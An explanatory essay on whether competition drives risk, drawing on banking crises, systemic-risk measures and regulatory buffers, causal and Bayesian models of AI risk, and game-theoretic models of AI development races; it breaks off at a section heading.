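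Production pressure existed in the nuclear industry. In the late 1940s, a committee of government advisers under the physicist Edward Teller considered the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, the Atomic Energy Commission's least safe. The committee asked the contractor, General Electric, for "foolproof" safety devices. The company never found any, but the United States needed Hanford's plutonium for the Cold War. Bartel writes that in 1953 General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from the chain of small malfunctions and mistakes that would lead to it. Within eight months, the company found that it could not get realistic figures. Even with such figures, the calculation would have left out the arms race, which was the reason for running the reactors.

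## Bank competition and the 2008 financial crisis

Banks can fail together for a shared reason. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound by itself. Afterwards they also began to measure the condition of the whole banking system and to require every bank to hold more capital when lending grew dangerously fast. They had to find an indicator of a shared condition and decide how to respond when it rose. Anyone who treats the AI race as an upstream cause of risk faces the same two problems.

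### Safe banks in a dangerous system

A common measure of a bank's risk is value at risk (VaR). A bank's 99% weekly VaR is the loss it should exceed in only one week out of 100. If X is the bank's loss, VaR is the number for which

P(X ≤ VaR) = 99%

This formula uses no information about other banks. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they hold different assets and fail independently, about one bank fails every ten years, and the other nine can take over its customers. If all ten hold the same assets, they fail together about once a century, and none of them is left to lend. Each bank's score and the average number of failures are the same in both cases.

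In the years before 2008, many institutions bet on American mortgages. Subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit histories, grew from 9% of new mortgage lending in 2000 to 20% in 2006. While house prices rose, a borrower in trouble could sell the house or refinance. When prices fell, loans that had looked like separate risks defaulted together.

Risk measures based on recent losses gave little warning of the crisis. Liberty Street Economics (2011), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that extreme losses are rare by definition, so risk seems low after a run of good years and the estimate jumps only after the next disaster. Economists also describe a "volatility paradox", in which risk builds during calm periods because calm encourages risk-taking.

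### Did competition loosen lending?

Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, used over 50 million American mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006 to study why lenders became less careful. Their main measure of lending standards was the share of applications that lenders refused in each of 379 metropolitan areas. They compared each area with itself over time and controlled for nationwide changes, house prices, incomes, unemployment and the number of applications.

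Subprime lenders refused about half of all applications. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of competing lenders (roughly 65%) was associated with a refusal rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a similar increase in the number of applications with a rate 4 points lower. Among prime lenders, who serve people with good credit histories, the number of competitors made no clear difference.

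Dell'Ariccia and colleagues also studied how established subprime lenders behaved when new ones arrived. For every 10 percentage points of the local market that newcomers took, the established lenders' refusal rate fell by about 1.5 points. The newcomers could borrow a little more cheaply, and the researchers concluded that the established lenders were "forced" to lower their standards to keep up. Earlier refusal rates had almost no correlation with the arrival of newcomers, so they probably did not attract them.

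This is fairly direct evidence of a race to the bottom, but it has weaknesses. In one check, when the researchers used migration into an area to isolate changes in the number of loan applications, the estimated effect of competition changed sign and was no longer statistically significant. For prime and subprime lenders combined, having more competitors was associated with slightly more refusals. The abstract of the journal version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (2012), attributes the looser lending to growing demand for loans and does not mention competition.

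Lenders also refused fewer people in areas where they sold more of their loans to investors within a year. A lender that sells a loan has less to lose if the borrower defaults. So competition was probably one of several causes. A drop of 3 percentage points from a refusal rate of 50% is also not large.

Theory is also inconclusive. A bank has a reason to check unfamiliar applicants carefully, because a rival may have already turned them down. In a boom, more applicants are new to every bank, so checking is less useful and standards fall. But when more banks enter a market, rejected borrowers have more places to try again, so each bank sees more of them and has a reason to tighten standards.

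### Contagion and common exposures

Economists use two kinds of model to explain why many banks can fail at the same time. In a contagion model, losses spread through links between banks. Suppose banks A, B and C each have $5 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

1. Bank A loses $13 billion on its own loans. Its capital covers $5 billion, and it fails owing $8 billion that it cannot repay.
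2. Bank B had lent A that money. B loses $8 billion, which is $3 billion more than its capital, so it fails too.
3. Bank C had lent to B and loses $3 billion. It survives with $2 billion of capital.

Only A made bad loans to the public. If a rule had capped B's lending to A at $4 billion, B would have survived, and A's other creditors would have borne the rest of the loss.

In a common-exposure model, banks can fail together without having lent each other anything. Suppose instead that each of the three banks holds $40 billion of mortgages, and falling house prices reduce their value by 15%. Each bank loses $6 billion, and all three fail at the same time. More capital or holding different assets from one another would have helped, but limits on lending between banks would not.

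Real crises combine the two. A bank that needs cash sells assets, which lowers their price and causes losses at every other bank that holds them. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, consider such indirect effects larger than those that pass through contracts. They describe the effects as a series of rounds. Say that every $1 lost by one group of banks costs another group 50 cents, and the reverse. If the first group loses $4 billion, the second loses $2 billion, which costs the first another $1 billion, and so on. The first group's total loss is

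4 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = $5.33 billion

The second group loses half as much, $2.67 billion, so an initial loss of $4 billion has doubled to $8 billion.

A race among AI developers mostly resembles the common-exposure model. Competition can push all of them to shorten testing at the same time, even if they have no dealings with one another. Losses don't spread between developers as they do between banks, since an accident at one company doesn't leave its rivals with unpaid debts and may even bring them customers. But competitive pressure can spread if one developer's early release makes the others hurry.

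The 2008 crisis is an imperfect analogy for AI development because falling house prices hit all the banks within a short period. Competition could raise every AI developer's accident rate without making the accidents happen at the same time. For accidents to coincide, the models would probably need something else in common, such as a flaw from similar training data.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU's AI Act overlooks failures of this kind. The Act ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This approach is closer to the old way of supervising banks, because a regulator who examines large models one at a time can miss a fault shared by several smaller ones.

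### CoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier proposed a measure, CoVaR, that connects the risk of one bank to the risk of the system. The "Co" stands for "conditional". CoVaR is the financial system's VaR given that a particular bank is in a particular state:

P(system's loss ≤ CoVaR | state of the bank) = 99%

They calculate it once with the bank in distress, meaning that its loss equals its own VaR, and once with the bank at its median result. The difference is called ΔCoVaR. If losses follow a normal distribution, then

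ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × σ × ρ

where σ is the standard deviation of the system's losses and ρ is the correlation between the bank's losses and the system's. The 2.33 comes from the choice of a 99% level.

Take two invented banks in a system whose weekly losses have a standard deviation of 2%, and suppose that the average loss is zero:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the bank's losses | 6% | 3% |
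| Correlation with the system | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The bank's own VaR | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| System's CoVaR, bank at its median | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| System's CoVaR, bank in distress | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| ΔCoVaR | 0.9 points | 3.7 points |

Bank A has twice the value at risk (VaR) of bank B, but distress at B is associated with a much worse outlook for the financial system. A supervisor who assessed each bank separately would worry more about A. Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a weak link between VaR and ΔCoVaR, the change in the system's VaR when a firm goes from its normal state to distress, among leading American financial firms at the end of 2006.

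"CoVaR" also forecasts ΔCoVaR from characteristics such as a firm's size, how much it had borrowed and how far it relied on short-term funding. The forecast from the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that appeared in the crisis, so some of the danger was visible while markets were still calm.

ΔCoVaR does not measure how much damage a bank causes. If a hundred small banks held identical assets, each would have a high ΔCoVaR because they would usually be in distress at the same time, but rescuing one would do almost nothing for the rest. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such banks "systemic as part of a herd". Similarly, if a government broke up a large bank into ten identical small ones, each would have the same ΔCoVaR, in percentage terms, as the original.

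CoVaR can therefore alert a supervisor to a problem without showing how to fix it. Adrian and Brunnermeier advise regulators against using it as an explicit target or basing taxes on it.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

After the crisis, regulators added a countercyclical capital buffer to Basel III, the international rules on bank capital. Under guidance from the Bank for International Settlements, each country's authority monitors whether lending is growing fast enough to endanger the financial system. If the authority judges that it is, it can require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. When the danger materialises, the authority removes the requirement so that banks can use the capital to absorb losses and keep lending.

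According to BIS's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, the buffer's main purpose is to protect banks from the consequences of a credit boom, and slowing the boom is a possible extra benefit. In a causal graph, the buffer mostly weakens the arrow from the boom to bank failures rather than reducing the boom itself.

A bank that lends in several countries averages those countries' buffer rates, weighted by its lending in each. If 60% of its lending is in a country with a 2% buffer and 40% is in one with a 0.5% buffer, its rate is 1.4%. The requirement depends on where the borrowers are, not where the bank is based. Later guidance from the BIS also lets an authority apply a buffer to one kind of lending, such as home loans.

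The standard guide for setting the buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-term trend. If lending to households and businesses equals 150% of GDP and the trend is 140%, the gap is 10 percentage points. Critics point out that the gap is hard to measure and question how well it predicts crises, especially in emerging economies. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many of the criticisms have merit but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

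Authorities don't have to follow the gap mechanically. The ECB (2019), the euro area's central bank, calls the approach "guided discretion", meaning that officials consult the indicators and then use their judgement. In *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, Döme and Sigmund examined decisions across Europe and found that authorities followed neither the Basel guide nor the variables recommended by Europe's systemic risk board.

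### How well a boom predicts a crisis

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) tested warning signs in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. Credit growth alone was a weak predictor. Even an increase of two standard deviations raised the chance of a crisis within three years by only about 11 percentage points.

Credit growth and asset price growth predicted crises much better together than either did alone. Greenwood and colleagues put a country in the "red zone" if its credit growth over the past three years was in the top fifth of the sample and its asset price growth was in the top third. They did this separately for businesses, using business debt and share prices, and for households, using household debt and house prices. The chance of a crisis within three years was about 7% in normal times, 45% in the business red zone and 37% in the household red zone.

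They also tried a looser "yellow zone", with credit growth in the top two fifths and price growth in the top two thirds. Each alarm in this table is one country in one year:

| Warning sign | Alarms | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises with a warning in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
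| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more crises. Even the looser yellow-zone test missed nine crises. Seven of them came soon after an earlier crisis, when credit and prices were unlikely to be booming.

Some of the false alarms were just early. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The 2002 and 2003 alarms count as false because no crisis followed within three years, although the boom eventually ended in a crisis.

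Booms in other countries can also put a country at risk. In 2007 Germany was far from the red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. When Greenwood and colleagues included that share in their estimate, they put Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37%, and its crisis began in 2008.

Whether a warning justifies action depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of a crisis, B the benefit of acting if the danger is real, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile on average if

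pB > (1 − p)C

In the business red zone, where the probability of a crisis is 45%, acting is worthwhile unless the harm from acting on a false alarm exceeds about 82% of the harm that acting prevents in a real crisis (0.45/0.55). In either yellow zone, the probability is 20% and the limit is 25%. Greenwood and colleagues suggest mild measures in the yellow zone and stronger ones in the red.

They found that economic output was roughly normal after false alarms, and took this as a hint that false alarms may do fairly little economic harm. This is weak evidence because it shows how countries fared when a boom ended without a crisis, not what they would have lost if their governments had restricted lending unnecessarily. Some alarms may also look false because a government acted in time.

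### When competition makes banks safer

The buffer responds to credit growth, not to competition. Economists disagree about whether competition makes banks riskier. In 1990 Michael Keeley argued that it does, because it reduces a bank's charter value, V, which is the future profits the bank would lose by failing.

Suppose a bank can make either safe loans that earn $4 billion for certain or risky loans that earn $10 billion with a probability of 80% and otherwise ruin it, with depositors or their insurer covering the remaining losses. Let V be the value to shareholders of the future profits the bank will earn if it survives. The safe loans are worth $4 billion + V to shareholders, and the risky ones are worth 0.8 × ($10 billion + V), so the safe loans are better if V is above $20 billion. If competition cuts V from $30 billion to $10 billion, the bank will switch to the risky loans.

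Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, showed that more competition between banks can instead reduce risk. In Keeley's account the bank chooses the risk, but borrowers choose risks too. A bank with few rivals can charge more interest. A firm that borrows $100 at 4% can make a profit from a safe project that returns $108. At 10%, the same project would leave the firm unable to repay, so it has a reason to try something riskier that might return $130. More competition would lower the interest rate and make the safe project profitable again. Boyd and de Nicoló also reviewed the empirical studies and described the evidence as "mixed".

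Even if competition leads to safer loans, the banks themselves may not be safer. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* models banks that may choose less risky loans when thin margins bring them closer to failure. But thin margins also leave them less profit to absorb losses, and this effect is larger than that of the safer loans. Strong competition can also give banks less reason to build up capital as a precaution.

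Whether competition raises or lowers risk therefore depends on who controls the risk, how much a firm loses by failing, and how much of a loss its profits can cover. The effect can also differ within an industry, as it did between prime and subprime lenders. Keeley's argument applies most easily to AI, since a developer that expects large future profits has more to lose from a disaster. But if a developer thinks it will earn those profits only by finishing first, expecting them also gives it a reason to hurry.

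### A buffer for the AI race

A regulator could apply the idea of the buffer to AI by tracking an indicator of competitive pressure and tightening safeguards for every developer when the pressure rises. The indicator might be how many weeks developers leave between finishing a model and releasing it, or how closely rival releases follow one another. Past some threshold, for example, all developers would have to test for longer and let outsiders monitor their models. Because the rule would cover everyone, no developer would lose its place to a rival by complying.

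Such a rule can be justified without proof that competition causes accidents, as long as accidents are more likely when the indicator is high and the extra safeguards work. If the harm from unnecessary testing is a tenth of the benefit of testing when the danger is real, the rule is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above about 9%.

Estimating that chance would be the hard part, because Greenwood and colleagues had 50 crises to learn from and AI regulators have no comparable record of disasters. Regulators could start with less serious events, such as security breaches and faults that developers discover after release, but an indicator that predicts small failures might not predict large ones. If an indicator relied on developers' own reports, they could also manipulate it, for instance by claiming to have finished a model earlier than they did.

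In a crisis, authorities release a bank's capital buffer so the bank can use the money to cover losses. AI developers, unlike banks, can't build up a reserve of testing to use later, so a regulator would have good reason to keep stricter rules in place after a serious accident.

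## Causal graphs of AI risk

A regulator who orders longer testing whenever competition rises assumes that a chain of causes leads from competition to accidents. Researchers have drawn several graphs of AI risk that could include such a chain. One of the most ambitious graphs includes competition three times but has few numbers, and the graphs with the most detailed numbers omit competition.

### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

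In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI safety. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger successor, built in software that can represent probabilities. The model's modules cover the routes to high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost all the mental work people are paid for), how fast such AI would then improve, whether training might give it goals of its own, how much safety research would help, and the possible bad outcomes.

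Competition appears in three places. The first is a module on the race to high-level machine intelligence, which feeds into the estimates of how AI will progress. The second is the leading project's head start over its rivals, which *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* treats as one influence on whether that project could overpower everyone else. The third is a failure mode called "Extreme Moloch", in which AI does what people want but competition between those people destroys most of what they value. This can happen even if every AI system works as its developers intended.

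The same word therefore covers an upstream cause, a gap between rivals, and something close to a final harm. To find out what easing the race would achieve, an analyst would have to change all three.

The arrows in the MTAIR diagram are a bigger obstacle to estimating how reducing competition would affect the risk of catastrophe. An arrow from one variable to another means that learning about the first should change your estimate of the second. By that convention, a barometer would have an arrow to tomorrow's rain, even though moving its needle wouldn't prevent the rain. Some of the arrows are also causal, but the notation doesn't mark which. The diagram can therefore help someone forecast a catastrophe, but it can't supply P(catastrophe | do(less competition)).

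The team hoped to fill the diagram with experts' probabilities, but began with a more modest exercise in which people sorted cards labeled with terms from the field into groups and discussed their choices. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that experts can't usefully give probabilities for a term if they mean different things by it. The team had tried these methods on one another but not yet on outside experts.

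Later work put numbers on a much narrower argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case that AI systems which seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith broke the case into six propositions, such as that people will be able to build these systems and that aligning them will be hard, and multiplied their probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) presents a model of his argument. Competition is not one of the six propositions, so a user who thinks the race matters has to raise several of the probabilities by hand, such as the one for incentives to deploy these systems. In a comment under the article, the organiser of a workshop on the model reports a related worry, that concentrating on power-seeking AI overlooks disasters with no "bad actor" behind them.

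Building such models by hand is slow. Carlsmith spent months on this one, according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, which introduces a later project to automate the work.

### Bayesian networks and copulas

Touzet and colleagues, who mostly work at the non-profit SaferAI, reviewed the tools that other industries use to put numbers on risks that depend on one another. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable comes with a table of probabilities, one set for each combination of its direct causes. Here is a small one, with invented numbers:

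```
competition → testing → accident
```

Competition is fierce in half of all markets. Developers cut testing short 80% of the time when competition is fierce and 20% of the time when it is mild. A serious accident follows short testing 30% of the time and full testing 10% of the time. The probability of any combination is then

P(competition, testing, accident) = P(competition) × P(testing | competition) × P(accident | testing)

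The last term leaves out competition because no arrow runs directly from competition to accidents. The accident rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% in fierce markets and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14% in mild ones, which averages to 20% overall. We can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If all we know about a market is that it has had an accident, the probability that competition there is fierce rises from 50% to 65% (0.5 × 26% ÷ 20%).

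Touzet and colleagues favor Bayesian networks because they combine data with expert judgement and leave the assumptions open to inspection. But they warn that the graph is a strong assumption and hard to check. Their own example connects misalignment, insufficient testing, attacks on the system and harmful outcomes. It has no variable for the competition that might cause insufficient testing, which is the mediator in the example above.

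A copula does a different job. It joins separate probabilities into a joint one without any claim about causes. Let X and Y be a developer's safety margins against accidents and theft, so that an accident happens if X falls to x or below, and a theft if Y falls to y or below. The copula is the function C for which

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(P(X ≤ x), P(Y ≤ y))

In the report's first example, accidents had a probability of 20% and thefts 25%. C, the probability of both, would be 5% if the two were independent and 20% if they were as closely linked as possible. Its true value was 6.5%. An insurer who has to pay for both could use that figure without knowing what produced it, but a government deciding whether to slow the race would need to know the cause, because the figure would be the same if accidents somehow caused thefts and competition affected neither.

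### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of attack, such as criminals holding a small company's data to ransom. For each they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the probability of success is a product:

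P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ is success at step i, and B is the AI model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of hacking tasks. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, the three steps of an attack succeed 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $50,000. Then 24% of attempts succeed, and victims lose $12 million a year. If a better AI model raises the first step's success rate to 75%, the annual loss rises to $18 million.

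Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how such probabilities change with the benchmark score, but only for one of the nine kinds of attack. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model play five invented experts. In seven of the nine cases, the estimated damage was higher when attackers used the AI of late 2025 than when they used no AI.

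Competition between developers has no node in these networks. The benchmark score is a root node, meaning no arrow runs into it, so the networks start with a capable model and don't represent why it exists. That is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model it has already built, but two possible effects of competition would be easy to add. Competition could raise the benchmark score sooner, and it could weaken the safeguards that keep criminals from using a model's full abilities. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards because determined attackers could get around them, but suggested adding a factor for safeguards as they improve.

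### Holding testing fixed

In the small network described earlier, fierce competition raises the accident rate from 14% to 26%. An analyst trying to be careful might compare only developers who test for the same length of time. Whether competition is fierce or mild, the accident rate is 30% among developers who cut testing short and 10% among those who test fully. The analyst would conclude that competition is harmless, even though it causes 12 accidents for every 100 developers in fierce markets.

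Competition acts through testing time, so an analyst who holds testing time fixed removes the effect they were looking for. Statisticians call this over-adjustment. The same would happen if someone used SaferAI's networks to compare a fierce race with a mild one while holding the benchmark score fixed.

Holding a mediator fixed is right for estimating the effect competition has through other paths, rather than its total effect. Suppose competition also exhausts the staff, which adds 2 percentage points to the accident rate however long the testing lasts. The total effect of competition is then 14 points, 12 through testing and 2 through exhaustion. If a regulator is about to impose full testing on everyone, competition would still add only the 2 points from exhaustion, so that is the relevant effect.

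Over-adjustment can even reverse the sign of an effect. Imagine that half of all developers have careless managers. Careless managers always cut testing short, and careful ones do so only when competition is fierce. Accidents follow full testing 10% of the time and short testing 20% of the time, and careless managers add another 20 points. These are the accident rates:

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
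|---|---|---|
| All developers | 25% | 30% |
| Developers who cut testing short | 40% | 30% |

Fierce competition causes more accidents, but it seems to prevent them among developers whose managers cut testing short. In a mild market, all of these managers are careless, while in a fierce market half are careful people under pressure. An analyst who holds testing fixed is therefore comparing careless managers with a group that includes careful ones.

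The opposite mistake is to treat competition and short testing as separate causes whose effects add up. A scorecard for the original network might start from the 10% accident rate after full testing, then add 12 points for fierce competition and 20 for short testing. It would give a developer that shortens testing under fierce competition a 42% chance of an accident, when the true figure is 30%. Fierce competition adds its 12 points by making short testing more common, so the scorecard counts that effect twice.

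### Adding losses and multiplying probabilities

Competition's place in a scenario can also cause confusion. In their introduction, Sienicki and Sienicki list "competitive deployment" beside misaligned AI, misuse and organisational failure as mechanisms that could start a catastrophe, but they later argue that competition often acts through other mechanisms instead of starting anything itself. It can do both. Competition starts the scenario if a company releases a dangerous model purely to beat a rival, but if the company merely tests less, some other failure has to follow before a catastrophe occurs. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for each step, so proof that competition shortens testing would not show that shorter testing leads to disaster.

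As the opening section showed, expected losses can be added together whether or not the losses share a cause, but the chance of several losses at once depends on whether they do. If each of nine kinds of cyberattack has a 10% chance of costing $1 billion in a given year, the expected total is $900 million in both cases. The chance that all nine happen in the same year is one in a billion if they are independent and one in ten if a single cause always sets off all of them. This difference matters to an insurer that would go bankrupt if it had to pay for all nine at once.

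The rule for expected losses applies to sums but not products, and SaferAI's estimates multiply the number of attacks by the damage from each. If half of all years have 100 successful attacks costing $1 million each, and the other half have 300 costing $3 million each, multiplying the averages gives 200 × $2 million = $400 million a year. The true average is $500 million, because attacks cost more in the years when there are more of them. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* lists the assumption that risk factors are independent as one of the method's open problems.

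### When effects run in a loop

Competition speeds up AI development, and more capable AI makes winning more valuable, which intensifies competition. Like the loop between poverty and illness, this one fits into a Bayesian network only if each variable has a date:

```
capability 2027 → competition 2027 → capability 2028 → competition 2028 → …
```

Each year's capability also carries over to the next. To see what the dates are for, suppose that, on an invented scale, competitive pressure is half of capability and capability grows each year by the amount of the pressure. Capability starts at 100, so pressure is 50 and capability reaches 150 a year later. Diplomats can reach an agreement that reduces pressure by 20 for one year, either 2027 or 2029.

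What matters for safety is less the level of capability than whether people can keep it under control. Sienicki and Sienicki write the difference as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do, and C_control is people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. Let control also start at 100 and grow by a steady 60 a year:

| Year | Control | Capability, no agreement | Capability, agreement in 2027 | Capability, agreement in 2029 |
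|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2028 | 160 | 150 | 130 | 150 |
| 2029 | 220 | 225 | 195 | 225 |
| 2030 | 280 | 337.5 | 292.5 | 317.5 |

Without an agreement, the gap in 2030 is 57.5. An agreement in 2029 reduces it by 20, while an agreement in 2027 reduces it by 45, because the earlier agreement also prevents the extra competition that the extra capability would have caused. A graph with a single undated node for competition could not represent this difference.

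For questions that cover longer periods or need more detail, a simulation of stocks and flows is easier to work with than a dated graph, which would need 600 nodes to track ten variables monthly for five years. Stocks are quantities that build up, such as capability or the number of trained safety staff, and flows are the rates at which they change. The table is a very crude simulation of stocks and flows. A fuller one could take much shorter steps and include delays, such as the time it takes to train an inspector.

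A simulation needs an equation for every flow, whereas drawing an arrow in a causal graph requires only the claim that one thing affects another. If pressure were 40% of capability instead of half, simulated capability in 2030 would be 274 even without an agreement, and the gap would open in 2031 instead of 2029. Sienicki and Sienicki treat G as shorthand because there is no agreed scale for capability or control, and they note that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate. A graph is also better for analysing past data, because it helps identify which variables to hold fixed.

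### False precision

Most of the arrows in these graphs, and nearly all of the numbers, are based on opinion. Martin and colleagues report that the specialists who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a median estimate of 9.15% for the risk of an existential catastrophe. But one curve fitted to the specialists' answers implies that half of such experts would put the risk below 1%, and a tenth would put it above 15%. The 9.15% figure is therefore not meaningful to two decimal places, and it may not be accurate even to the nearest percent.

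SaferAI's experts struggled even with an easier subject. One estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the starting figure. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents.

Better estimates would not help if the graph's structure were wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that experts on catastrophic AI risk dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. A reader of SaferAI's summary suggested asking experts directly how much total damage they expect. An expert estimating the total can allow for victims improving their defences, which SaferAI's models leave out. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree with how the modeller combined the steps.

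Touzet and colleagues warn of a "quantitative bias", the habit of giving numbers more weight than they deserve because they look exact. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, considers the error bars for some AI risks unacceptably large and recommends describing scenarios for those risks instead. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also promotes ways to express uncertainty without probabilities.

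Defenders of causal graphs usually reply that people who avoid them make the same assumptions without writing them down. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* argues that anyone who makes a decision about AI has already assigned probabilities implicitly. A board that ranks theft of model weights above competition has assumed something about how much theft would remain if competition eased, and nobody can correct that assumption unless it is written down. SaferAI cites the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Its numbers drew fierce criticism, but it found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures regulators had worried about. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later began with minor events of this kind.

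This is a good argument for drawing a causal graph, but a much weaker one for reporting a single number from it. An assessor who doesn't know whether competition makes developers protect their model weights better or worse can calculate the ranking under both assumptions. If competition ranks first both times, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If not, the assessor knows to look for evidence of how competition affects weight security.

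## Evidence on whether racing lowers safety

Most of the evidence that competition makes AI less safe is theoretical. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of AI races, and one team has had volunteers play a simple race game online. Researchers have also measured how competition affects quality in other fields, such as protein research and car inspections. Nobody has yet measured how much competition changes the accident rate of AI developers, so the case depends on how well this indirect evidence applies to them.

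### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later ones build on. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

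A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard will therefore hold back as long as

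(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety to 0.6 without tempting the laggard to overtake. If the teams are exactly level, safety is zero even when they dislike each other only slightly. (Δ/e is also the safest of several possible outcomes. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard might take no precautions at all despite being sure to lose, and the leader would then have to drop to 0.3 to stay in front.)

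In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fiercer competition, meaning greater enmity, never makes the race less dangerous. But the model can't be evidence that precautions slow developers down, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that they do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly describes the claim that racing increases various risks as "a central assumption" of its arguments. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. A race would reward that kind of work, so it would be wrong to subtract it from capability, as the model does with c − s.

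### Why more information can raise the risk

One might expect teams to behave better if they knew how the race stood. Armstrong and colleagues found that they often behave worse. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that skill matters much more than skimping on safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
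|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, all choose the same level of safety. When μ is 2, they choose total safety, because cutting corners would improve their odds of winning too little to be worthwhile. If both teams' capabilities are public, a leader that is far ahead still chooses total safety, so the risk is no lower than without that information. But a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions, which raises the risk.

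A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. A weak team can win only if the other team is weak too, and when μ is large, this happens less often than the two teams being close in capability. Private knowledge is therefore safer than public knowledge in the first two rows. In the last row, both teams are always fairly weak, so public knowledge is safer.

The result depends on the best score winning for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If the two teams' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

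e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity, and m is how decisive a lead is. A team that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, except when the race is highly decisive.

The benefit comes from pairs of rivals who discover they are far apart and compete less hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

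Armstrong's teams also choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. In this model, secrecy makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while before release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

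Different models therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a government should make developers disclose their capabilities. To decide, the government would need to know whether a small lead is enough to win the race, and whether developers can see each other slow down in time to slow down too.

### More rivals, bigger dangers and safer technology

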